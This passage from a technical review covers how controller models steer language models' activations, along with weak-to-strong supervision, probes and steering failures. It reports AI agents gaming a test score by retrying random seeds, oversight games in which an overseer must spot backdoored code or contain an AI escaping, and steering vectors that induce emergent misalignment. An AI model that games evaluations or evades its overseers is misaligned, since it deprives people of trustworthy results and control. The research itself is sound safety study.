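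*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) makes this practical by separating the choice of layers from the change of coordinates. For each layer of the second model, its method, MATCHA, takes a weighted average of the first model's layers. For example, the second model's layer 10 might use 20% of the first model's layer 5, 50% of layer 6 and 30% of layer 7. A small network then converts every average into the second model's coordinates. The percentages depend on the prompt, and keeping them the same for every prompt made the map less accurate.

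The tests covered all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For maps from smaller to larger models, the nearest match to the predicted activation was the correct one 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.6% when the method paired layers by relative depth. The gain was largest between models from different families. Layers mostly corresponded in order, but each target layer was predicted from several neighbouring source layers, and using only the best one lowered accuracy.

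A method that fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers did worse, at 62.7%. This is weak evidence against linear maps, because the training data came from the last tokens of about 1,000 prompts. A regression with well over a thousand inputs needs more examples than that. Bello and colleagues, by comparison, used 10 million tokens.

To transfer steering, MATCHA maps the activations of the model being steered into the space of the model that supplied the vector, applies the vector there and maps the change back. Averaged over all pairs, this steered better than the other ways of aligning the models. Sudakov and colleagues also transferred a probe that detects false answers. They scored it by how often it ranked a false answer above a true one. When a larger model used a smaller model's probe, MATCHA scored 0.658, barely above the 0.654 from pairing layers by depth. When a smaller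 model used a larger model's probe, the gain was clearer, from 0.664 to 0.693.

### Moving RISER's router

A router has to interpret the target's activations as well as change them, so moving it is harder than moving a direction. Ye and colleagues tried this with RISER on MATH. Their table is easy to misread, but the printed gains match the unsteered scores only if each row is the model being steered and each column is the model on which the router was trained. Read this way, the gains in percentage points are:

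| Steered model | Score without steering | Own router | Router from Qwen 7B | Router from Qwen 14B | Router from Qwen 32B | Router from Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8 | +6.5 | – | +4.9 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.6 | +6.2 | +2.5 | – | +4.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.7 | +5.5 | +2.1 | +2.9 | – | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.9 | +4.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | – |

A router kept 75% to 82% of the gain from the target model's own router when moved to a smaller Qwen model, and 38% to 53% when moved to a larger one. The 7-billion-parameter model's router raised the larger models' scores to 58.1 and 59.8, better than a static vector (56.4 and 58.8) but worse than asking for step-by-step reasoning (58.9 and 60.8).

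The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with its own router (53.3) than with the router from either larger model (51.7 and 52.1). These scores don't support Ye and colleagues' suggestion that a larger model's router guides a smaller model along reasoning paths the smaller model can't discover alone.

It is also unclear what they moved between models. They describe applying each router "directly", without tuning. But Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions and those of the 14-billion-parameter model have 5,120, so a router built for one can't accept input from the other. Neither the main text nor the appendix on transfer explains how they handled this mismatch. The main text implies that they moved the vectors along with the router, but another passage requires each model to use vectors extracted from that same model.

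They may have used a conversion that the paper omits. Or the source model may have read each question and produced six strengths, which they then applied to the target's own vectors. The second set-up would be especially interesting because a smaller model would be steering a larger one based on its own reading of the question, but the paper doesn't show that this happened. Without some form of translation, the gains within the Qwen family are hard to explain, because models of different sizes normally start training from separate random weights, so there is no reason to expect their coordinates to match.

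### What carries over

RISER's routers failed to transfer between Qwen and Llama, but Ye and colleagues don't report fitting a map between the models' activations, so the failure doesn't rule out moving directions between families. Xing and colleagues did fit a map, using two models' activations on ordinary photographs without emotion labels. It raised the average cosine similarity between matching emotion vectors from near zero to 0.47, and the mapped vectors steered the second model. With photographs of neutral faces, which are closer to the task, the similarity reached 0.70. Xing and colleagues also combined vectors from three models into a shared set that steered two Gemma-3 models not used to build it.

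Evidence from text models is less clear. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Agarwal, separate from *BOReFT*, on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Directions translated from another model produced an effect 71.0% of the time, and the target model's own directions did so 68.0% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. A baseline reached 65.7%, so this measure barely distinguishes good vectors from poor ones.

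Part of a steering vector may also be specific to its model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), models with one of ten induced traits wrote text whose content was unrelated to the trait. Adding a model's own vector for that trait improved its predictions of such text, more reliably when the same model had written the text. It isn't clear how a map fitted on ordinary shared text could translate this part of the vector. Two models from one family probably have fewer of these differences, and a shared tokenizer makes it easy to pair their activations token by token.

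Directions are also simpler to move than policies. A direction needs one map and a new strength. An activation-reading controller needs a map in each direction:

h′ = h + A · V · π(E · h + q)

Here h is the larger model's activation, E and q convert it into the small model's coordinates, π is the policy learned on the small model, V is the small model's concept basis, and A converts the resulting shift back. Errors in E can make the policy choose the wrong strengths, and errors in A distort the shift even when the strengths are right. The policy's thresholds and strengths are also tuned to the small model. Cho and colleagues' policy was brittle to changes in strength even within a single model, so a policy moved to a larger model may tolerate little error.

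A designer can avoid much of this by moving only the concept basis and relearning the strengths on the larger model. Finding them with a search like Han and colleagues' would take far less work than training a router by reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have tested a router moved through fitted maps against one trained on the larger model with the same mapped vectors.

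## What weaker supervisors have achieved with stronger models

A mapped vector can fit a larger model well and still do harm if the controller misjudges when to use it. Most studies of how well a weak judge can direct a stronger model have the weaker model label training data for the stronger one, rather than steer its activations. If the stronger model, the student, then outperforms its supervisor, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

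### GPT-2-level labels for GPT-4

The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study that used weak models to stand in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest.

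Their main measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to label science questions from the SciQ dataset for its student, Qwen-14B. GPT-2 was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%, so the PGR was 13.2 / 28.7 = 0.46. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, the student scored only 4.3 points higher than its supervisor, but the PGR was almost the same (0.45) because the gap to close was smaller.

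On 22 text classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the stronger model could recover more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where the stronger model usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when the models were fairly close in size. This task is the closest of the three to alignment in practice, because developers use such predictions as the reward when they train assistants.

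Burns and colleagues improved the text results with a confidence loss, which mixes each weak label with the student's current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student is confident that it is true. At equal weights, the training target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the label no longer pushes the student towards "false". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, training models of intermediate size in sequence, each labelling data for the next, improved results. This brought only small improvements on text tasks and none on preferences.

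Supervising a superhuman model could be harder than these experiments suggest. GPT-4 learned from text written by people who could do the tasks, so the weak labels only had to bring out an ability demonstrated many times in that text.

### Which mistakes the student copies

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues found that students copy some mistakes, but larger students copy fewer. Copying also increases during training when the gap between the models is large. On the text tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

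Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain which mistakes a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a simple function to representations the model already has. The strong model learns a mistake if it depends on something that the strong model's main representations capture and the weak model's miss. Suppose a weak model can't recognise sarcasm and labels sarcastic film reviews as positive. A strong model that represents sarcasm well can learn the rule "sarcastic means positive" and apply it to every new review. If the weak model's mistakes follow no pattern that the strong model represents, the strong model may memorise them but won't repeat them on new examples.

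The size of this overlap can be estimated without correct labels, and it tracked how well weak supervision worked in experiments with 52 language models. Knowing more is therefore not enough for a strong model to correct mistakes. In the sarcasm example, the student's better understanding lets it copy the mistake consistently.

It follows that the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students trained to minimize squared error. In the simplest case, the student's error is

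student's error = error after training on correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error

They give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the student's error after training on correct labels is 2. If the student can represent 1 of the supervisor's 5 units of error, its own error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent 4 of them, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

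Li and Cai also prove that, in general, no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which supervisor to trust. They construct two situations with identical unlabelled data in which the best weighting of two supervisors is reversed. The label-free predictions of Xue and colleagues are consistent with this result because they concern trends and rest on assumptions about the models' representations. A modest number of correct labels is enough to choose between supervisors, and that number depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student.

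More weak labels can also make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a student with exactly the same capacity as its teacher. The student learns too little if it has too few labels, but with too many it can reproduce the teacher's noise along with the signal. With an intermediate number of labels, it can outperform the teacher, because the limited data prevent it from copying everything.

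### Unfamiliar data and selective trust

Weak supervision becomes less reliable when the supervisor labels data unlike its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the stronger model trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor.

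Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns a weight for each. If three supervisors give an image a 90%, 80% and 10% chance of showing a deer, equal weights produce a combined label of 60%, while weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 produce 78%. RAVEN alternately adjusts the student and the weights to bring the student's predictions and the combined label closer together. On its own, this could give the most weight to whichever supervisor happened to resemble the untrained student, so training starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree.

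Jeon and colleagues report improvements of 55% on image classification, 57% on text classification and 33% on preference alignment over the best alternative for each task. RAVEN usually gave the most accurate supervisor the highest weight, although it had no correct labels to go by. But neither step can detect a mistake that all the supervisors share, and such mistakes are likely in the standard set-up, where the supervisors differ only in their random seeds.

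Lang and colleagues instead let the student ignore some labels. They train it to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When that prediction is above 80%, the student learns from its own answer, and otherwise it learns from the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows PGR for a Qwen-14B student on SciQ and two reading-comprehension datasets:

| Supervisor | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
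|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All weak labels | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| GPT-2 | Selective | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | All weak labels | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Selective | 71% | 41% | 45% |

The confidence loss made the student worse than GPT-2 on BoolQ, so trusting the student's own answers is not always safe. The selective method did best in all six cases, but it needs extra information, correct labels from another dataset, to learn when the student knows an answer.

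### A training method found by AI agents

AI agents devised the methods with the highest reported PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

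One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, is close to activation steering. It searches the strong model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using only the requirement that the model's answers be consistent. This search can't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. For this choice, the weak model has to be right only slightly more often than wrong. The method then gives more weight to training examples on which the direction and the weak label agree.

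The result may not generalize. The agents could submit unlimited predictions and see the test score each time, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents exploited this, for instance by trying random seeds and keeping those that happened to score well. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. Another method, which had scored 0.78, gained only 0.5 points, within the noise, when the researchers tried it with Claude Sonnet 4.0 on Anthropic's production training system.

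### When the stronger model resists

In all these experiments, the student simply learns from whatever labels it gets. A strong model that works against its supervisor is a harder case. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, the system used for chess players, and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

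| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden faults in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated escape | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for intermediate models that oversee one another in steps. Success falls further as the gap in ability widens. Debate had the best results because more capable models were better judges but hardly better at misleading a judge. In the code game, extra ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. The same gap can therefore be manageable in one task and almost hopeless in another, so a controller's chances depend on what it has to detect.

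### Directing a frozen model through its words

Other weak models direct a strong one while it works and leave its weights alone. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) describes an early method that uses two copies of a small model, one tuned on human preferences and one untuned. The large model proposes several continuations, and the search favours those with the highest

score = log p_tuned − log p_untuned

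Suppose the tuned copy gives one continuation a probability of 2% and the untuned copy gives it 1%. Its score is log(2%/1%) = log 2 ≈ 0.69. For another continuation, the tuned copy gives 3% and the untuned copy gives 6%, so the score is −0.69. The search picks the first, even though the tuned copy gives the second a higher probability, because the score measures only what tuning changed. Even if the small models score continuations badly, the search can only pick text that the large model could have generated without them.

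*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a small adviser model to write guidance for each question, and adds that guidance to the larger model's prompt. The reward depends on the larger model's answer. Training doesn't require access to the larger model's weights or activations, so the method works with commercial models. Designers can also train the adviser with a cheap model and then use it with an expensive one.

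Shen and colleagues trained a steering agent that works over a longer task. At each step, it first makes a yes-or-no judgement about whether to intervene, and it reasons at length and writes an intervention only if the answer is yes. During training, the researchers return to points in earlier attempts, try several interventions at each, and also let the agent continue without one. An intervention earns a positive advantage only if its result beats the average of all these continuations. Steering raised a search agent's score by 1.84 points without this training and by 6.66 points with it. In a team of five agents, an untrained steerer that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points and increased turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1, while the trained one raised the score by 5.34 points.

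These gains say little about weak overseers, because the steerer is stronger than the agent it learned to direct.

*Allspark* is a better test. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Allspark*, have a weak teacher and a frozen strong student take turns extending one chain of reasoning, after which the student writes the answer. They train the teacher beside a frozen copy of itself, with a reward for the copy's correct answers, and then replace the copy with the stronger model. These are the results for Qwen3-4B with teachers based on Qwen3-1.7B:

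| Teacher | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Untrained | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Trained to help a partner | 96.1% | 82.8% |

The teacher trained to solve problems alone also scored 89.8% in mathematics without a partner, so its help lowered the stronger model's score to match its own. Training the teacher to help a partner removed nearly all of the harm, but the gain in reasoning was two questions out of 128. The results were more encouraging in the largest experiment, where a 276-billion-parameter teacher raised the best score of a 975-billion-parameter model on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from 78.1% to 81.6%. The same teacher improved a model from another family, Kimi K2.6, by 11.5 points. Part of that gain may come from fewer unfinished answers, because the procedure explicitly asked the assisted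 model for an answer, while the model on its own had to finish unprompted.

The mathematics results have a simple explanation. Let p be the strong model's accuracy without help, f the share of its wrong answers that an intervention fixes and b the share of its right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p) · f − p · b

When the target's accuracy p is 0.969, a teacher that fixes half of the wrong answers gains about 1.6 points, but loses all of that gain if it also breaks 1.6% of the right ones. At p = 0.5, the same teacher could break up to half of the right answers before doing net harm. As the target gets stronger, its controller therefore has to become much better at leaving right answers unchanged.

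### From live repairs back to training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Woodpecker Distillation*, use live interventions as training data. Both models have 4 billion parameters, but the weak one solves 36.8% of a set of mathematics problems and the strong one 53.4%. The researchers interrupt the strong model partway through a solution, insert a short hint from the weak model and let the strong model continue. Among problems the strong model had failed, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 24.2% to 26.2%. The test leaves out problems the strong model solved by itself, so it can't measure how often hints spoil a solution that would have been right.

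The next step is to find out which hints helped. A checker that knows the correct answers sorts the hints into successful and unsuccessful ones, and the researchers compare how the two groups change the strong model's next-word probabilities. The training target for a word v is

q(v) ∝ p₀(v) · [p₊(v) / p₋(v)]^η

where p₀ is the probability without a hint, p₊ and p₋ are the averages after successful and unsuccessful hints, and η sets the strength of the correction. (The method also caps extreme ratios.) Suppose there are two possible words, and the first has p₀ = 20%, p₊ = 30% and p₋ = 10%. With η = 1, its target probability is 49%.

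After this training, the strong model solved 54.8% of the problems without any hints, about 25 more out of 1,763. When Wang and colleagues left out the unsuccessful hints, accuracy fell to 22.1%. The training therefore needed the weak model's bad hints as well as its good ones, but the bad hints helped only because the checker could tell the two apart.

### What carries over to activations

The approaches differ in what happens to a weak model's mistakes:

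| The weak model supplies | What can stop a mistake |
|---|---|
| Training labels | The student may not learn it, and designers can test the student before using it |
| A choice among continuations | The strong model proposes only text it finds plausible |
| Advice in text | The strong model can read the advice and disregard it |
| Steering strengths | Nothing checks the shift before the next layer receives it |

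When a controller picks the wrong strengths, the program adds the wrong vector. Later layers may happen to cancel part of it, but the target isn't trained on the controller's mistakes, so it can't learn to filter them out. A high PGR therefore doesn't show that a weak model can steer activations well while the target runs.

The findings do apply to work done in advance, such as building the concept basis. Suppose a weak model sorts texts into two equal groups and mislabels a random share ε of each. With enough texts, the mean-difference vector becomes

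v_weak = (1 − 2ε) · v

At GPT-2's accuracy on SciQ, the error rate ε is 0.353. The vector is then only 0.29 times as long as it should be, but it points in the right direction, so scaling it to length 1 corrects it completely. A live controller with the same accuracy that had to decide whether to add or subtract the vector would choose wrongly on 35% of questions, and those mistakes would not average out. The vector is also distorted if the weak model's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if the weak model labels every long answer as true, the vector will also encode length.

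The warning about accuracy also applies here. In the toy model with strengths of 2 for caution and −1 for eagerness, the probability of "Sorry" was 73%. If the controller sets caution to 1 instead, the probability falls to 50%. An equal error in eagerness, 0 instead of −1, lowers it to 27%. Designers should therefore judge a controller by the target's steered output, not by how close its strengths are to the right ones. They should include unfamiliar inputs, since the weak supervisors of Jeon and colleagues became less reliable on them.

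The selective method suggests steering less, as a safeguard, when the target is likely to be right without it. *Latent Reward Steering* already does this using the target's uncertainty. RAVEN's learned weights could also combine several controllers, though this helps only if the controllers make different mistakes.

No published study seems to have had a separate, weaker language model read the situation and set a stronger model's activations. *UniSteer* (2026) comes close. It uses a frozen language model to encode a written condition, and a second network uses the encoding to edit the target's activations. But the condition is supplied to the language model, which only has to represent a request, not judge whether the target needs steering. HyperSteer is nearly as large as its target, and it isn't clear whether a smaller model read the questions in RISER's transfer tests.

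A direct test would give a 1-billion-parameter model the text of each question and let it set five steering strengths in an 8-billion-parameter target. Comparing the results with those from the best fixed strengths would show whether reading the question helps the small model choose. Having the same small model write advice to the target instead would show how much the target benefits from being able to ignore bad suggestions.

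## How steering by a controller goes wrong

A controller that does well on its training data can still fail in use. It may misread an unfamiliar input, or read it correctly but add a vector that has little effect. The vector may also have the intended effect but make another part of the answer worse. Sometimes the controller does what its training rewarded, but the reward was a poor measure of what its designers wanted.

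### Unfamiliar inputs

An activation-reading controller learns from a limited range of activations, and its training doesn't determine its output outside that range. In *Guiding Giants*, for example, training pulls the magnitude s towards 0 or 1, but nothing keeps it between them. Suppose s = 0.1x, where x is an activation value that lay between 0 and 10 in training. At x = 30, s would be 3, and the controller would steer three times as strongly as its designers intended. At x = −5, s would be −0.5, and the controller would push the target away from refusing. Restricting s to between 0 and 1 would prevent both errors, but the controller could still misclassify a harmful prompt as harmless.

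Hegazy and colleagues warn that their controller may overfit and do worse on new categories of harm, or on harmless requests unlike those it trained on, though it did achieve high refusal rates on datasets outside its training data. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning have a mixed record on new tasks. RISER's router improved performance on six tests outside its training set, while Cho and colleagues' MMLU policy hurt performance on GSM8K.

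The largest measured failures come from probes, which read a model's activations without changing them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One standard design missed 9.98% of harmful short prompts and 87.88% of harmful long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the misses on long prompts to 1.34%, but training then took 22 times as much computation. A design that scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score missed only 3.03% of harmful long prompts without training on any. The first design's failure therefore came largely from how it combined information across tokens. A steering controller that combined information the same way would probably have the same weakness.

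Probes can also fail because the same activations mean something different on a new task. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one task did poorly on long answers from another, but new probes trained on the second task worked well. The activations still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed. A controller with this problem would need training examples from the new task, and more examples from the original task wouldn't help.

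Milder changes do less harm. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests probes on a task where the model must match entities with obligations described earlier in the prompt. In all six models tested, the probes remained a better guide to errors than the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material changed, even though the probes were not retrained.

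Yang and colleagues tested learned steering controllers by switching the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The table shows how much each method changed the ratings of Gemma-2-2B's answers, compared with the unsteered model in the same language. Each rating runs from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the English improvement in overall score that remained in the other languages.

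| Method | Concept gained, English → others | Relevance lost, English → others | Fluency lost, English → others | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| Prompt imitation, strength set per token | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 57% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |
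| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 43% |

HyperSteer expressed the concept as strongly as before but damaged relevance and fluency at least twice as much. FLAS lost more than half of its effect on the concept. Misreading can't be the whole explanation, because the mean-difference vector, which doesn't read activations, also lost more than half of its improvement. Heyman and Vandeputte's imitation method computes a strength from every token's activation and kept 92% of its improvement, so reading activations doesn't necessarily make a controller fragile.

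### Readable states that are hard to steer

A controller can read a state correctly and still be unable to change it. Suppose a model stores the same fact in two numbers, so that its activation is (c, c), but later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second number recovers c perfectly. Adding (0, 5) to the activation changes the probe's reading but not the model's output.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between belief and action in gpt-oss-20b. The model moved around a small grid, described in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained a small network on the activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of a stretch of the model's reasoning to predict how decided the model was about its next move. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured values,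 compared with 0.64 for predictions based on reasoning length.

Steering at the same tokens had almost no effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move made the model choose that move in 3.6% of cases, and adding a random direction of the same length did so equally often. Even replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from a decision that favoured another move made the model choose that move in only 20.8% of cases.

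The network predicted how decided the model was, while the steering tried to change which move it chose. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the choice of move is readable from these activations but not steerable through them. The researchers also had no steering direction known to work on this model, so a better one may exist. They conclude only that the interventions they tried did not reliably control the action.

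Changing the text worked far better. The researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move in at least 90% of cases when its eventual choice had a probability below 95%, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

One likely reason for the difference is that the 12 tokens were a small part of the reasoning, which had a median length of 1,480 tokens. The model could still draw on everything it had written earlier. Its preferred move also usually stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so steering near the end may come too late.

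Other states can be both read and steered. In *Legible Failures*, a controller compared the answer that a probe read from the activations with the model's output, and steered towards the probe's answer only when the two differed. Accuracy rose on all eight models.

### Models that recover from steering

Steering can also work at first and then wear off while the vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders and set the strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

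In one case, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it was explaining probability. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to optics.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of all answers its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models restarted successfully in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses answers that returned to the question without saying so.

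Size may not explain the difference. Only one of the models had 70 billion parameters, and it also differed from the others in architecture or training. Gemma-2-27B is more than three times as large as Llama-3.1-8B, yet both were below 1%.

Part of the recovery comes from the model reading its own off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama an off-topic opening, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. A steered model given the same kind of opening tried in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. On-topic text didn't fully explain why the steered model stayed on topic after a restart. Setting 26 related SAE features to zero cut successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%.

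The same tendency could weaken useful steering. A prompt telling the model to get back on track if it strayed raised successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%, so an ordinary instruction to stay on topic might work against a controller that steers the answer away from the user's request. Nobody has shown this for refusals, and refusing a harmful request is a much more natural response than talking about body positions when asked about probability.

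### Damage to the rest of the answer

Steering that achieves its goal usually makes the model worse in other ways. Yang and colleagues plotted how strongly each method made the model express a concept against the average of eleven side effects, such as lost knowledge and increased bias. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the model expressed the concept more strongly. On Gemma-2-9B, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average side effect of 0.12, adjusted for each measure's range. Learned interventions generally did less damage for the same effect than vectors computed directly from activations.

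Weak steering sometimes improved an unrelated measure as a side effect, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. If steering did only general damage, the vector's direction wouldn't matter, so these side effects probably come from other concepts that share part of the vector.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured how steering damages summaries of conversations, news stories and scientific papers. They steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters towards a topic, a sentiment, toxicity or simpler language. Strengths above 2 substantially reduced quality in every model. As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that fitted the steering, such as happy events in a summary steered towards positive sentiment, and then repeated words associated with the steering vector. Steering for sentiment led to more invented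 facts than steering for simpler language, perhaps because a model can simplify a sentence without changing its meaning. Larger models stayed coherent and accurate at strengths that badly damaged the summaries of smaller ones.

Some side effects were one-way. Steering Qwen3-32B towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment hardly changed toxicity. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, so designers can't use it to detect such a difference. They have to steer with each vector separately and measure both properties.

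Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off whenever the current activation was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the intended effect. Adding a prompt helped more. On Gemma-3-12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a prompt changed sentiment about as much as steering at 1.5 without one. At high strengths, the combination still damaged the text.

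### Misalignment from a narrow vector

A steering vector can have effects that its label doesn't describe because of how it was made. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from the changes that such fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. They found that steering the original model with these vectors can have the same effect.

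They then measured how often six models gave coherent, harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests. Steering with a vector derived from insecure code raised the rates from below 5% to between 11% and 58% on one set and between 15% and 62% on the other. The steered model had a higher rate than the fine-tuned one in every comparison. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause comparable increases, so the effect depends on the content of the training examples.

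The experiment shows that steering weakened refusals across many subjects. Because every test prompt was a harmful request, the experiment provides less evidence about answers to ordinary questions, where earlier studies of emergent misalignment found some of their most surprising results.

The effect also depended heavily on strength. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.32% at a strength of 1 and 37.38% at 2.5. A designer who tested this vector only at strength 1 would have thought it almost harmless, even if the controller could raise the strength to 2.5. At strength 5, the rate fell to 0%, but only because the output had become nonsense, with just 4 of 313 answers coherent.

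### When the reward measures the wrong thing

A controller trained to minimize harmful answers would get a perfect score at strength 5. Its designers want a model that is both safe and useful, and the reward is a measurable proxy for that goal. Over-optimization means continuing to raise the proxy after the real goal starts to suffer.

This example uses numbers reported for the controller in *Guiding Giants*. Hegazy and colleagues set the constant α by hand, but suppose a learner chose it by trial and error. The learner's reward is the refusal rate on toxic requests, while its designers care equally about that rate and the win rate on harmless prompts.

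| α | Refusals (the reward) | Win rate on harmless prompts | Sum (the real goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82.4 | 49.6 | 132.0 |
| 2.0 | 93.0 | 49.8 | 142.8 |
| 2.5 | 94.3 | 47.8 | 142.1 |
| 3.0 | 94.8 | 45.2 | 140.0 |
| 4.0 | 95.1 | 42.1 | 137.2 |

The reward and the real goal rise together up to α = 2, after which the reward keeps rising but the real goal falls. The learner picks α = 4, which gains 2.1 points of refusals over α = 2 but loses 7.7 points of win rate. Weighting refusals and win rate equally is arbitrary, but α = 4 is best only if a point of refusals is worth more than ten points of win rate.

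A small action space, the set of interventions available to the controller, limits one cause of over-optimization. Suppose a grader's errors average zero and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A search over N settings tends to pick one that the grader has overrated, but the expected error in the winner's favour is at most

σ · √(2 ln N)

Five strengths with ten possible values each give N = 100,000 and a limit of 4.8σ. A free vector of 4,096 numbers with ten possible values each gives a limit of 137σ. If σ is 2 percentage points, luck can inflate the expected score of the best mixture by at most 9.6 points. The limit for the free vector is 275 points, which is too large to constrain a score out of 100.

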